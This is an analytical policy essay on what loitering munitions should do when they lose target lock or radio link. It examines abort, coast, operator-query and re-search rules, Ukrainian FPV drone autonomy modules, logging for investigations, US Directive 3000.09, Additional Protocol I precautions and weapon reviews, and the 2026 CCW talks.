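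Accounts differ about why this failed. The Navy said the Jagvivek was in restricted waters. Her captain, P.M. Mirchandani, said that he had followed a course the missile range gave him, and that the range had told him he was clear of the danger area 40 minutes before the missile hit. Both sides spoke within about a day of the accident, before the Navy completed its inquiry. If the captain was right, the people responsible for the search area knew about the ship and misjudged where she was.

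The exercise took place in a closed area, with days of notice and no enemy, conditions that an army at war will seldom have. When a munition searches for a truck on a public road, other drivers don't have these protections, and the operator can't warn them.

### What makers claim about finding a target again

Makers of camera-guided munitions now advertise searching again as an improvement. FLIR claims its system can "reliably re-acquire targets after full occlusion or signal loss". Full occlusion means something completely hides the target. The company doesn't explain which signal it means. If it means the radio link, the munition would be choosing what matches its lost target when nobody could watch or object.

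FLIR's description leaves some doubt about how finished the technology is. In one passage FLIR says the system already re-acquires targets reliably, but in another it says "an improved system will enable" this. A feature that would let the software learn a new target when the operator marks it is still in development. As evidence, FLIR offers a sequence of infrared pictures of a track that continues through an occlusion. It doesn't report the rates of correct and wrong matches or describe what else was in the scene.

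FLIR also advertises a munition that can call off its own attack, reposition and attack again. Software settings determine whether a person approves each step, supervises or isn't involved at all. The hardware is the same in every mode, so inspecting it wouldn't show whether the munition would ask the operator before locking on again. FLIR contrasts this munition with tracking modules that cost $100 or less and easily lose their targets in clutter. FLIR has an obvious interest in the comparison, but the cheapest munitions plausibly can't yet search well enough for operator approval to become an issue.

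AeroVironment claims that the processor in the Switchblade 600 Block 2 lets it "detect, classify, and engage" moving targets with less work for the operator. The company calls the software "automatic" target recognition in one place and "aided" in another. Aided recognition suggests targets to a person, who might not be needed if recognition is automatic.

Neither company cites an independent test. The closest public evidence comes from the civilian benchmarks, on which trackers do badly in crowded scenes. A useful test of searching for a lost target would put several similar trucks in the scene and report correct matches, wrong matches and searches that found nothing. In some runs, the testers would drive the designated truck away while the munition has lost track of it. Any match in those runs would be wrong, so they would measure how often the munition picks another truck when its target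 is gone.

### When searching again is the better response

The best argument for searching again is that the munition may hit the chosen target when coasting would hit bystanders. Suppose the truck was passing a bus stop when smoke hid it, and has since driven another 50 metres. A munition that coasts to the truck's last known position hits the bus stop. If it searches instead and finds the truck, it hits its target and the people at the stop are much safer.

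The invented figures support this. A munition that coasts for 10 seconds towards a truck somewhere on a straight road has a 5% chance of hitting it and about a 14% chance of hitting at least one of the other three trucks. With three lookalikes in view, a searching munition hits the right truck in 39 to 54 of 100 attacks and a wrong one in 12 to 27. In the remaining 34 it finds nothing and can still abort, while the coasting munition always comes down somewhere. The comparison is rough because the two examples rest on different assumptions, but the roughly tenfold gain in hits on the right truck is large enough that even sizeable errors in the figures would not erase it.

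Searching again is harder to justify when the alternative is self-abort. Self-abort gives up all the hits on the right truck, but it also avoids the 12 to 27 strikes on trucks that nobody chose. If the other trucks might be carrying families, aborting seems clearly better. If the target is the only truck on an otherwise empty road, a search is very unlikely to find a wrong one, and aborting gives up the attack for little benefit.

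Whether the munition attacks the designated object therefore depends on the target description it uses and on what else is nearby. If it searches a small area for the individual truck, it will usually attack the one the operator chose. If it searches for any object of the same kind, it will do so only if there is a single candidate. If it searches for anything on a list of target types, it will attack the chosen truck only by chance.

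Even when the munition finds the right truck, the circumstances the operator judged are less likely to still hold. The software compares trucks and doesn't count the people around them. The operator approved an attack on an open road, but in 7 seconds the truck may have pulled into a petrol station.

A human can still stop the attack if the link works and the new lock comes early enough. If the munition finds a match 4 seconds after the loss, it is 180 metres from its old aimpoint, with 6 seconds left. The link delay and the turn away take 4 of those seconds, so the operator has 2 seconds to notice that the lock is new and check that it is on the right truck. A munition that breaks off and circles before it searches gives the operator far more time, but the target can drive farther in that time, and the larger search area may contain many more similar vehicles.

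## Fallback rules for when the radio link is lost as well

A munition that loses its radio link as well as its lock can still abort, coast or search again, but it can't ask the operator, so someone must have decided beforehand which of these it will do. That person may be a commander planning the particular attack, or a programmer at the manufacturer who wrote one rule for every munition it sells.

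An enemy can make a munition lose its target and its radio link at the same time. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* explains that a jammer blocks the operator's signal by flooding the drone's frequencies with energy. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach roughly 200 to 300 metres, so a drone loses its link during the final approach. Hills and buildings can also block the signal.

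If the truck in the example carries a jammer that reaches 300 metres, and its crew releases smoke as the munition comes into range, the munition loses link and lock together, 7 seconds before its last abort point. In the invented alarm figures, the software reports a lost track in 14% of attacks. If the link is down in half of all final approaches and the two failures are unrelated, 7% of attacks involve both. The failures are probably related, because a crew that switches on a jammer when it hears a drone may well use smoke too.

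The link can also fail in only one direction. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes video that Russian forces reportedly intercepted from a Ukrainian drone. A signal-loss warning appears in it several times. Since the Russians could record the warning, the drone was evidently still sending video while it had trouble receiving commands. An operator in that position may see an attack going wrong but be unable to stop it. If the munition can receive commands but the operator has no picture, asking the operator for a decision achieves little.

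### Drones that finish an attack without a link

Most of the public evidence comes from Ukraine, where pilots steer small first-person-view (FPV) attack drones using video from the drone's camera. Jammers easily cut the radio link to these drones, so makers sell add-on computers that take over once the pilot has locked on to a target. One of the best documented is TFL-1, from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law.

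In a test outside Kyiv described in NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), the pilot selected a moving car and let go of the control stick once the drone had locked on. The drone, which carried no explosive, flew itself to the car. NPR reports that the module controls the last 500 metres of a flight. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, which summarises reporting by Le Monde, gives 400 to 500 metres. At 30 metres per second, the drone covers that distance in 13 to 17 seconds without needing anyone to steer.

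Velhan and CSIS both say the module costs $50 to $100. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, claims in TechUkraine's *The Algorithm of Victory* that it adds only 10% to the cost of a drone. The complete drone costs less than $1,000, according to Defence Matters.

In several accounts, a human picks the target. In Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, the pilot clicks on an object while the video still works, and the drone keeps heading for it after jamming cuts the connection. UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module* reports a similar claim from the maker of a drone with a different module, AURA AI, which highlights possible targets and homes in on one after the operator confirms the attack. The French research institute Ifri also finds that human operators keep control over lethal decisions. An analyst with one of Ukraine's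 drone regiments said in 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) that Ukraine increasingly uses drones that can finish a mission after losing contact with the operator.

The claimed hit rates come from the maker, from soldiers who use the drones and from interviews.

| Claimed result | Who makes the claim | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| All of the first 10 test launches with TFL-1 hit | Apparently the first front-line unit to buy it | Velhan |
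| About half of the first 20 combat strikes with TFL-1 succeeded | A drone pilot in the Nemesis brigade | Velhan |
| Hits rose from 20% to 80% with the company's products | Azhnyuk, from one brigade's preliminary results | Kyiv Independent |
| Strikes became 2 to 4 times as effective with TFL-1 | Azhnyuk | TechUkraine |
| Success rose from 10–20% to 70–80% with autonomous navigation in general | Interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies | CSIS |

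None of these figures comes from an independent test, and the samples with known sizes are small. A drone that hit 75% of the time would score ten out of ten in about one of every 18 sets of ten strikes. Ten hits in 20 strikes is consistent with a long-run hit rate from about 27% to 73%. CSIS also found that highly skilled pilots already succeed 30% to 50% of the time by hand, so they have less to gain than the headline figures suggest. Colonel Ruslan Shevchuk, whose brigade has used TFL-1 since March 2025, called it "a truly effective system" in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* (2025), but he gave no figures.

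*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, June 2025) is much more sceptical, and concludes that neither side was using AI-guided drones at scale. It cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years and called the technology "raw". He reported trouble with moving targets and cameras that couldn't recognise a target at 500 metres, the distance at which TFL-1 is supposed to take over. By October 2026, NPR was reporting that dozens of Ukrainian units were using The Fourth Law's drone. This wider use suggests that soldiers find the drone worth having, but doesn't show how often it hits the wrong thing.

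Even a reliable hit rate would not show where the misses landed, which matters most for judging human control. If 80 drones in 100 hit their targets, the other 20 came down elsewhere, perhaps in an empty field or on another vehicle. Defence Matters notes that the companies behind TFL-1 have published no false-lock rates.

### When the lock fails after the link

These accounts concern drones that lose the link but still see the target. There is little public evidence about drones that lose both. CSIS describes VGI-9, one of the most widely used targeting systems in Ukraine. If jamming disrupts the connection on the way to the target area, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds altitude, speed and direction until the drone has crossed the jammed zone. Once the pilot has locked on to a target, the drone completes the attack by itself. CSIS doesn't describe what happens if VGI-9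 then loses the target. It may hold its heading, as it does under cruise control, but that is a guess.

The closest thing to a documented case involves the Lancet-3, a Russian loitering munition. The Institute for the Study of War describes combat footage, published in January 2024, in which a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, turned aside at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. The tracker may have switched to the debris without registering a loss. Or it may have lost the vehicle, after which the munition either coasted or searched again and accepted the debris as a match. The institute doesn't report whether the operator still had a link.

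In 2026, several sources described drones that look for targets after the link has failed. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* said the operator can guide a drone to the target's area, where the drone searches for the target and identifies it on its own. He warned that an error on a long flight without contact could endanger civilians or friendly forces. Iryna Terekh, who heads the Ukrainian weapons maker Fire Point, told UNN that a human should still make the final decision. In Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War said the Hornet, a drone in Ukrainian service, can select its own target even without a connection.

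Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia has similar weapons, and that Russian forces struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use autonomous guidance. She adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, though it isn't clear whether the drones used that day could do all of this. Rob Lee, an American military analyst, said in the same week that automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors (UNN, *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage*).

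These accounts include no case of a drone that lost its operator's chosen target, could not ask the operator what to do, and locked on to something else. But a drone that can find its first target without a link has most of the software it would need to find a replacement. DroneXL (2026) stresses that The Fourth Law's current module handles only the final dash after lock, but the company plans to develop drones that search for targets and destroy them on their own.

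### Putting the responses in order

A fallback rule can combine several responses. For many attacks, a sensible order is to coast through a short gap, then ask the operator, then abort. The table applies this order to the truck example, with an invented one-second limit for the gap.

| Time since loss of lock | Link works | Link lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 s | Coast, in case the truck reappears | Coast, in case the truck reappears |
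| 1 to 7 s | Ask the operator | Abort at once |
| 7 s | Abort if no answer has arrived | The munition has already turned away |

Each step needs a time limit that leaves enough time for the next. With one second of link delay, the operator has five seconds to decide. CSIS reports delays of two to three seconds on FPV drones, which would cut the decision time to three or four seconds.

Aborting may also give the operator another chance to decide. If the jammer on the truck reaches only 300 metres, a munition that turns away soon leaves the jammed area, and the operator can then send it instructions while it circles. This won't help against long-range jammers.

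The best order depends on the target and on who might be near it.

| Target and surroundings | If the link works | If the link is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed target, almost certainly nobody nearby | Ask, then coast to impact | Coast to impact |
| Fixed target, people may be nearby | Bridge a short gap, ask, abort | Bridge a short gap, abort |
| Moving target, no similar vehicles and almost certainly no bystanders within reach | Bridge a short gap, ask, search a small area, abort | Bridge a short gap, search a small area, abort |
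| Moving target, similar vehicles or people within reach | Bridge a short gap, ask, abort | Bridge a short gap, abort |

The rules include coasting to impact only for targets that can't move, and searching only where there is a single vehicle to find. If people may be nearby, the order for a fixed target also ends in an abort, because someone can arrive, as the train did at Grdelica. The four-step order is hard to fit into 7 seconds, so a designer might have to shorten the time for asking the operator or leave out the search.

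The munition can't determine which row applies. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report, told the Kyiv Independent that the software on Ukrainian drones can distinguish a tank from a human, but not a soldier from a civilian. A person therefore has to judge the surroundings before the attack. If they don't know who is nearby, they should choose as if civilians were present.

Cost is a weak reason not to abort when the drones are cheap. The needless aborts that cost about $9 million in the earlier example would cost less than $95,000 with drones under $1,000 each. But the target may still escape, and Ukrainian units have another reason to prefer a strike. Defence Matters reports that confirmed strikes with TFL-1 drones can earn a unit points to spend on equipment, and an aborted attack presumably earns none.

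### Choosing the rule before launch

The people planning the attack could choose the fallback for each mission, since the table suggests that a single rule built into every munition by the maker will often be wrong. VGI-9 pilots already enter a PIN before each mission to activate the targeting function, so they could select a fallback at the same point.

The operator usually knows most about the target but may be tired, under fire or eager for a hit. A commander has more time and less at stake in one strike, but knows less about the particular road. The commander could set the limits, such as no searching in towns, and the operator could then choose any rule at least as strict.

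In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist S. Kate Devitt makes the most developed case for deciding in advance what an autonomous system should do when humans can't intervene. She proposes an "advance control directive", modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide.

Devitt argues that people can be responsible for a decision only if they make it freely, know enough about the circumstances and can act on their intentions. Training can speed up intuitive judgements but not careful reasoning, so if a weapon will act faster than people can reason, they have to do the reasoning beforehand. She suggests that commanders work through fast events in slowed-down simulations with lawyers and technical experts. They could spend an hour on the 7 seconds after the truck disappears, then run the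 attack again with a bus on the road. The directive would set out the missions and conditions it covers, the risks the commander accepts, who is responsible for what and which records the system must keep.

Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent has weaknesses. Doctors have used advance care directives since the 1970s, and much evidence shows that they fail to produce the results that matter. A patient's condition can change quickly, and it is very hard to discuss every possible change in enough depth. Devitt thinks armies should take these problems seriously, but she points out that they can restrict a machine to functions they can plan for, and that a machine won't change its mind, as a patient might.

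This reply works better for fallback rules than for most military decisions, because people can foresee the loss of both lock and link and discuss all of the few possible responses. They can't foresee everything that might be happening around the truck at the time. A munition can follow a directive to abort if the truck stays hidden for one second, but a directive to abort if the people near the truck are civilians is no use if the munition can't recognise civilians.

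Devitt accepts that commanders usually face less physical danger than patients, but replies that they still risk legal blame and moral injury, the lasting distress of having caused harm. Her argument doesn't remove another difference between the cases, which is consent. Patients consent to what doctors may do to their own bodies, and that consent is much of what makes the treatment permissible. The people in the other three trucks have agreed to nothing, so a directive can't make a strike on them acceptable in the way a patient's consent can, even if it makes the commander answerable for the strike.

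Consent also has to be informed. Devitt argues that a commander who receives only some of the relevant facts isn't free enough to be morally responsible. A commander who allows a munition to search again would need to know how often it accepts the wrong vehicle in conditions like those it will face. If the maker hasn't measured this, or won't disclose it, the commander is guessing. Operators may know even less. CSIS reports that they can learn to use autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, which is hardly enough time to learn how a tracker fails.

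War also pushes people towards permissive rules. Azhnyuk told NPR that if Russia lets AI make decisions and Ukraine refuses to, "we've lost", because human control takes minutes, hours or even days. A commander who believes this may sign whichever directive seems likely to produce the most hits. Devitt argues that any justified use of an autonomous weapon should have a directive so that others can examine the reasons, but she doesn't claim that having one justifies the use.

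### Whether agreeing to a rule is choosing a target

Suppose a commander lets the munition search for any military truck within 100 metres, and it hits one of the three trucks that nobody assessed. One could argue that the commander chose this truck indirectly, since people often choose through rules. An investor who tells a broker to buy a particular share when it falls to a certain price has chosen to buy it, even if the investor is asleep at the time.

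But the investor named the share, whereas the commander's rule is more like asking a friend to fetch "my coat, or one that looks like it" from a cloakroom. If the friend returns with a stranger's coat, the person who asked is responsible for the mix-up but never picked out that coat. Similarly, the commander is responsible for the strike because the rule could foreseeably lead to it, but never judged whether that truck was a lawful target. If the smoke had drifted differently, the same decision by the commander would have led to a strike on another truck or to no strike.

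Other fallback rules keep the choice of target with a person. Under an abort rule, the munition doesn't select a new target. If the commander examined all four trucks beforehand and approved an attack on any of them, a search limited to those four would hit a target that a person had chosen, as long as the software didn't mistake a newly arrived vehicle for one of them.

One way to test a fallback rule is to ask whether the person who approved it could have listed everything the munition might hit under that rule and judged each item. For a 2-second coast towards a parked truck, the list is short and the operator can see most of the items on the screen. Nobody could write such a list for a munition that searches a town for "vehicles". US policy sets a similar limit on semi-autonomous weapons, which may not select new targets by themselves after losing communications.

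### What a log must record

If the munition strikes one of the unassessed trucks, investigators won't be able to tell why from the wreck alone, because several quite different sequences of events could have led to the strike.

| What happened | Lock status over time | What else would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Track swap | Locked throughout | Pictures in which the tracked truck changes |
| New designation | Lost, then locked again | An operator's command before the new lock |
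| Re-search | Lost, then locked again | No such command, and a record of the objects the software compared |
| Coasting | Lost until impact | The position the munition was steering towards |

An operator can't tell from the on-screen label alone whether a drone is still attacking its original target or has switched to another. In the intercepted Ukrainian video, the message changed from "Aim" to "Attacking" when the drone locked on. A drone that lost its target and found another might display "Attacking" both times.

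The log should therefore include a picture of the target at designation and another at every new lock. It should also include the match score over time, the moment when the software marked the target as lost, and the state of the link in each direction. For every command, it should record when the operator sent it and when the munition received it. Otherwise, investigators can't distinguish an operator who never tried to stop the attack from one whose order didn't get through.

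To explain why the munition responded as it did, investigators also need the fallback rule (including its time limits and thresholds), the software version, and the name of the person who chose the rule. They can then check whether the munition followed the rule. If it did and still hit the wrong truck, the fault lies in the rule or in the decision to use it there. If it didn't, they should look at the software.

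Records are hardest to get when a munition has lost both its target lock and its radio link. It can't transmit its log, which the explosion will probably destroy. The operator's equipment records only what happened before the link went down. Devitt's directive would have the system report to its commander once communications return, but a munition that has hit something never reports. An army that relied on such reports would have good records of aborted attacks and almost none of strikes made without lock or link, so its fallback rules could look much safer than they are.

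Makers could add a memory chip that survives the impact, though this might noticeably raise the price of a $50 module. Test flights without explosives are a cheaper source of complete logs, and testers could jam the link and hide the target on purpose. In combat, the army can save a copy of the fallback settings on the ground before each launch. If those settings did not allow a second search, and the munition still hit another truck after the link failed, investigators could look for a track swap, a blind impact or a software fault.

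## What law and military policy require

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's 2023 policy on autonomy in weapons, comes closest of any public rule to dealing with a lost target. Under it, a weapon should complete an engagement within a time, an area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing.

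The directive covers munitions that home in by themselves on a target the operator selected, but not those an operator steers by hand. It is department policy, so it binds only the US military. It requires testing and training to give "sufficient confidence" that weapons behave this way, so one bad strike wouldn't prove a violation.

### The four responses under the US rule

Self-abort fits the rule most easily because it ends the engagement. The one doubt is about munitions that go back to circling, as Harpy does. The directive doesn't define "engagement", so it is unclear whether a munition that breaks off a dive and then attacks something else has begun a new engagement or continued the first.

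A munition that asks its operator whether to continue complies with the rule if it stops unless the operator confirms the attack. If it attacks unless told to stop, it breaks the rule whenever nobody answers, because a lack of response doesn't count as operator input. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive required weapons to "seek" input, which a munition could do by sending an alert that nobody received. The 2023 version uses "obtain" instead. The change may be only stylistic, but "obtain" in its ordinary meaning requires an answer. If the radio link is down, no answer can come, so the munition has to end the engagement.

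Coasting is harder to classify, because the rule applies only once the weapon can no longer finish the attack as intended. The weapon can still do so when a truck passes behind a lamppost, or when smoke covers a bridge and the commander was willing to hit those coordinates without a view of them. But a munition that has lost a moving truck for several seconds can hit it only by luck, and flying on to impact would then break the rule on any natural reading.

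A munition that searches again does not end the engagement or get operator input. It complies only if finding the truck it lost counts as part of the original engagement. That is plausible if the munition spends two seconds searching a small area for the same truck. If three similar trucks are nearby, it is hard to argue that the munition is still doing what the operator intended.

The weak point is the word "intended". If a commander records an intention to destroy military trucks anywhere in a district, very little that the munition does there could count as a failure. The directive limits this only indirectly, through its definitions of weapon types. It also doesn't push designers to make a munition abort whenever the track is briefly interrupted. The 2023 text specifies that minimising failures does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets.

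### The missing clause on lost communications

The 2012 Department of Defense directive required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications were degraded or lost, they would not select and engage targets that no authorised operator had selected. A 2017 revision, which changed only titles and references, kept this requirement. The 2023 directive doesn't contain it, so accounts that still describe it as US policy are out of date.

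| | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| **Limits on an engagement** | The intended timeframe | The intended timeframe, area and other constraints |
| **If the weapon can't keep to them** | End the engagement or seek operator input | End the engagement or obtain operator input |
| **Lost communications** | No selecting and engaging of new targets by semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms | No separate rule |
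| **Waiver of senior review in urgent cases** | Possible, except for the legal review | Possible, with no exception stated for the legal review |

Dropping the 2012 clause matters less than it appears to, because semi-autonomous weapons must still be intended to engage only targets an operator has selected. They skip senior review only if they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously, and a munition that picks new targets whenever its link fails has such a mode. Even under the 2012 clause, senior officials could approve a weapon with that behaviour as an autonomous one. The clause may not have covered small tube-launched munitions, because the 2012 text listed platforms and munitions separately.

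Still, the old clause gave engineers something definite to test. They could cut the link, hide the target and see whether the weapon chose another. Under the 2023 text they have to work out the same requirement from several separate provisions, and two engineers might reach different answers. (The missing exception for legal reviews probably matters less, because the 2023 directive requires those reviews in another paragraph.)

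### When a second search makes a weapon autonomous

Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon can find and track possible targets, suggest them to the operator, determine when to fire and steer itself to impact, provided the operator decides which targets to attack. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. The definition includes weapons that an operator can override, so a weapon with a wave-off button can still be autonomous.

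The directive counts missiles that lock on only after launch as semi-autonomous if their users rely on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that only selected targets are in the search area when the sensor switches on. It doesn't set a minimum probability, so a missile fired into a crowded strait might qualify if its crew did their best. The US Navy used a procedure of this kind in 1988, 24 years before the first directive, when it closed an area of sea off Hawaii, but its Harpoon still hit the Jagvivek.

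The same allowance is hard to apply to a second search. Planners can use procedures to clear one search area for one planned moment, but a munition that loses a truck in smoke searches again wherever and whenever that happens. Planners could in principle work out every place it might search and keep other vehicles away, but on a public road this is almost never possible.

Whether the munition is still semi-autonomous therefore depends mainly on what it searches for. If it searches only for the designated truck, a second search is arguably a continuation of tracking. If the operator examined all four trucks and designated them together, they may count as a "specific target group", and the munition could attack any of them and remain semi-autonomous. The directive's examples of such groups include a particular flotilla. According to the British minister's account of the Falklands attack, the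 Argentine pilots fired at the carrier group as a whole, so by this definition they had arguably selected the Atlantic Conveyor along with the warships. A munition that searches for any truck of the right model is an autonomous weapon, because a model isn't a specific group and the munition selects its own target.

The definition has a gap, though, because it depends on what the weapon is *intended* to engage. In the invented example with three lookalikes, between 12 and 27 of 100 searching munitions hit the wrong truck. Their maker could still say the search was intended to engage only the right one. The department would then treat the wrong strikes as failures of a semi-autonomous weapon, and the weapon would never go to senior review. A better definition would also depend on how often the search picks the wrong object in realistic tests. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons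 Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need an update rather than an overhaul. Second searches look like a good place to start that update.

The review requires three senior officials to approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding: the department's policy chief, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of either research or acquisition, depending on the stage. Before development begins, they must verify, among other things, that the weapon's logic for selecting targets accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. The directive exempts some autonomous weapons, such as supervised systems that shoot down incoming missiles, but none of the exemptions covers a munition searching for a truck.

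A software update can also trigger the review if it turns a fielded munition into one that selects its own targets. A munition like the one FLIR advertises, whose settings determine whether a person approves each step, would also need approval, even if the army planned to use it only with a person in control. Commanders in the field may not, on their own authority, modify a weapon to select its own targets. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review.

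### What changed in Washington in 2026

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, goes further than the directive by suggesting that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That statement is consistent with the doctrine if the doctrine is about weapons the military doesn't have yet.

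The doctrine doesn't amend the directive, but the two imply different responses when a weapon loses its target. If AI starts an action and a human only monitors it, the attack goes ahead unless someone objects. The directive requires a weapon that can no longer finish the attack as intended to get an answer from its operator before continuing.

In June 2026 a presidential memorandum on national security gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September, to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon seems not to have announced a new directive by late November, but it could have issued one without announcing it, since the April doctrine became public only because Bloomberg's reporters had seen it. Until a replacement appears, the 2023 directive is the best available guide to what the department requires.

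Congress has so far mostly asked for information. Its defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the department to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and the act for 2025 requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Neither law specifies what a weapon must do when it loses its target.

### Verifying the target and cancelling the attack

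International law has no separate rule for munitions that lose their targets. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the existing law of war applies to autonomous weapons, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take feasible precautions. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out those precautions in the most detail. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the treaty. The United States signed but never ratified it, though the directive requires everyone who uses these weapons to follow the law of war.

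Article 57 requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. An operator who watched a truck for several minutes may well have done this for that truck. If the munition then searches again and picks another, nobody has verified the second truck. Matching the second truck's shape to a stored description verifies that it is military only if every truck of that shape within reach is military, and someone would have to know that beforehand.

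The UN's amended protocol on landmines defines feasible precautions as those that are practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Very little checking is possible in the seconds after a munition loses its target, but the person who chose its fallback rule had much longer and could have asked what else was on the road. The duty to verify therefore applies mostly to the choice of rule before launch.

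The second duty in Article 57 is to cancel or suspend an attack already under way if it "becomes apparent" that the target isn't military or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. When a munition loses lock, nobody knows where the truck is or who is beside it, but that ignorance alone doesn't make any of these things apparent, so it doesn't trigger the duty. A munition that coasts through smoke might therefore break the US rule without anyone having violated the duty to cancel.

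That result seems strange, but the rest of Article 57 partly makes up for it. Planners must take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods, and an attack is unlawful from the start if its expected harm to civilians is excessive. If a munition coasts after losing its target, a commander who fires it at a moving truck in a busy town must take into account the places where it might land.

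### Whether the duty to cancel requires a way to cancel

If the link to the munition is down, an operator may see through another drone that a bus has stopped beside the target truck but have no way to call off the attack. Lawyers can read the duty to cancel in two ways in this situation.

On the narrow reading, Article 57 sets out what people must do when they learn certain facts, and it doesn't mention equipment. Nobody can recall a fired shell, as Horowitz and Scharre pointed out, yet the states that joined the protocol kept their artillery. On this view, the duty covers only people who can still act on it, so an operator without a link to the munition is like a gunner who has already fired.

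The broad reading is based on the purpose of the rule. If the duty didn't cover weapons without a wave-off, a manufacturer could remove the legal obligation by leaving that feature out. An army could do the same by switching off the video, since nothing becomes apparent to an operator who can't see. The comparison with artillery also weakens as flights get longer. A shell is usually in the air for about a minute, while a Switchblade 600 can fly for 40 minutes, long enough for conditions at the target to change, for example when a school day ends.

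If pushed all the way, the narrow reading would reward armies for not looking, and the broad one would outlaw even rifles, since a bullet cannot be called back. The duty to take precautions when choosing a weapon offers a more convincing answer. If an army has one munition with a reliable wave-off and another without, and civilians may well appear during the flight, it should use the first wherever that is feasible. In an empty desert it could use either. This gives advocates of a technical means of aborting most of what they want where civilians are at risk, and artillery remains lawful wherever its effects are lawful.

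One open question is what should happen when a planner chooses a munition that the operator can wave off, but jamming disables the wave-off after launch. Armies that expect jamming, as both sides in Ukraine now must, can't claim to be surprised by it. For them, the feasible precaution is a fallback rule under which the munition turns away by itself.

The munition's software may detect that the truck has gone several seconds before any person does. If what the software detects counts as "apparent", a self-abort could carry out the duty to cancel with no human involved. But facts about civilians and military value trigger that duty, and a tracker doesn't assess them, so a self-abort is only a useful substitute for carrying it out.

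### Reviewing a weapon before its first attack

Article 36 of the same protocol requires a state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewing only the hardware of a munition with several fallback rules would miss most of what matters, because the same munition might be lawful nearly everywhere when it aborts but unlawful in a town when it searches for any vehicle. Reviewers need to examine each rule the software allows and the surroundings in which soldiers will use the munition.

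Reviewers also need to know how often a second search picks the wrong vehicle, which FLIR, for example, doesn't report. They could demand that figure as a condition of purchase. The duty to review a weapon falls on buyers as well as on the state that developed it.

A software update can add a second search to a munition that has already passed review, while the weapon looks the same and may keep its name. The US directive requires a legal review when the department modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Article 36 refers only to new weapons, so a state could argue that an updated munition isn't new. That argument is weak if the update changes what the munition may hit, but would be stronger if it only makes its images sharper. Article 36 doesn't require states to publish their findings, so outsiders usually can't check which updates a government treated as new.

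### The UN talks and the vote of November 2026

States have discussed new rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its member states decide by consensus, so a few of them can block a decision that most others want.

On 4 September 2026, the CCW's group of government experts adopted the report of its sessions since 2024, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published under a subtitle that includes the question of whether this was "consensus without agreement". The report contains a set of elements for a future instrument, but the experts left open whether that instrument should be legally binding, as Anews notes.

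The main dispute in the autumn was over what to do with these elements. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to turn them into a treaty quickly, with 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Their proposal listed no prohibitions of its own. On 23 October, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days in each of two years and a draft protocol in 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Six days later, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 countries voted for a resolution that called for negotiations.

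The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on 21 November without agreeing to either plan. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that states agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts can still recommend a binding protocol, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said this path was "not closed".

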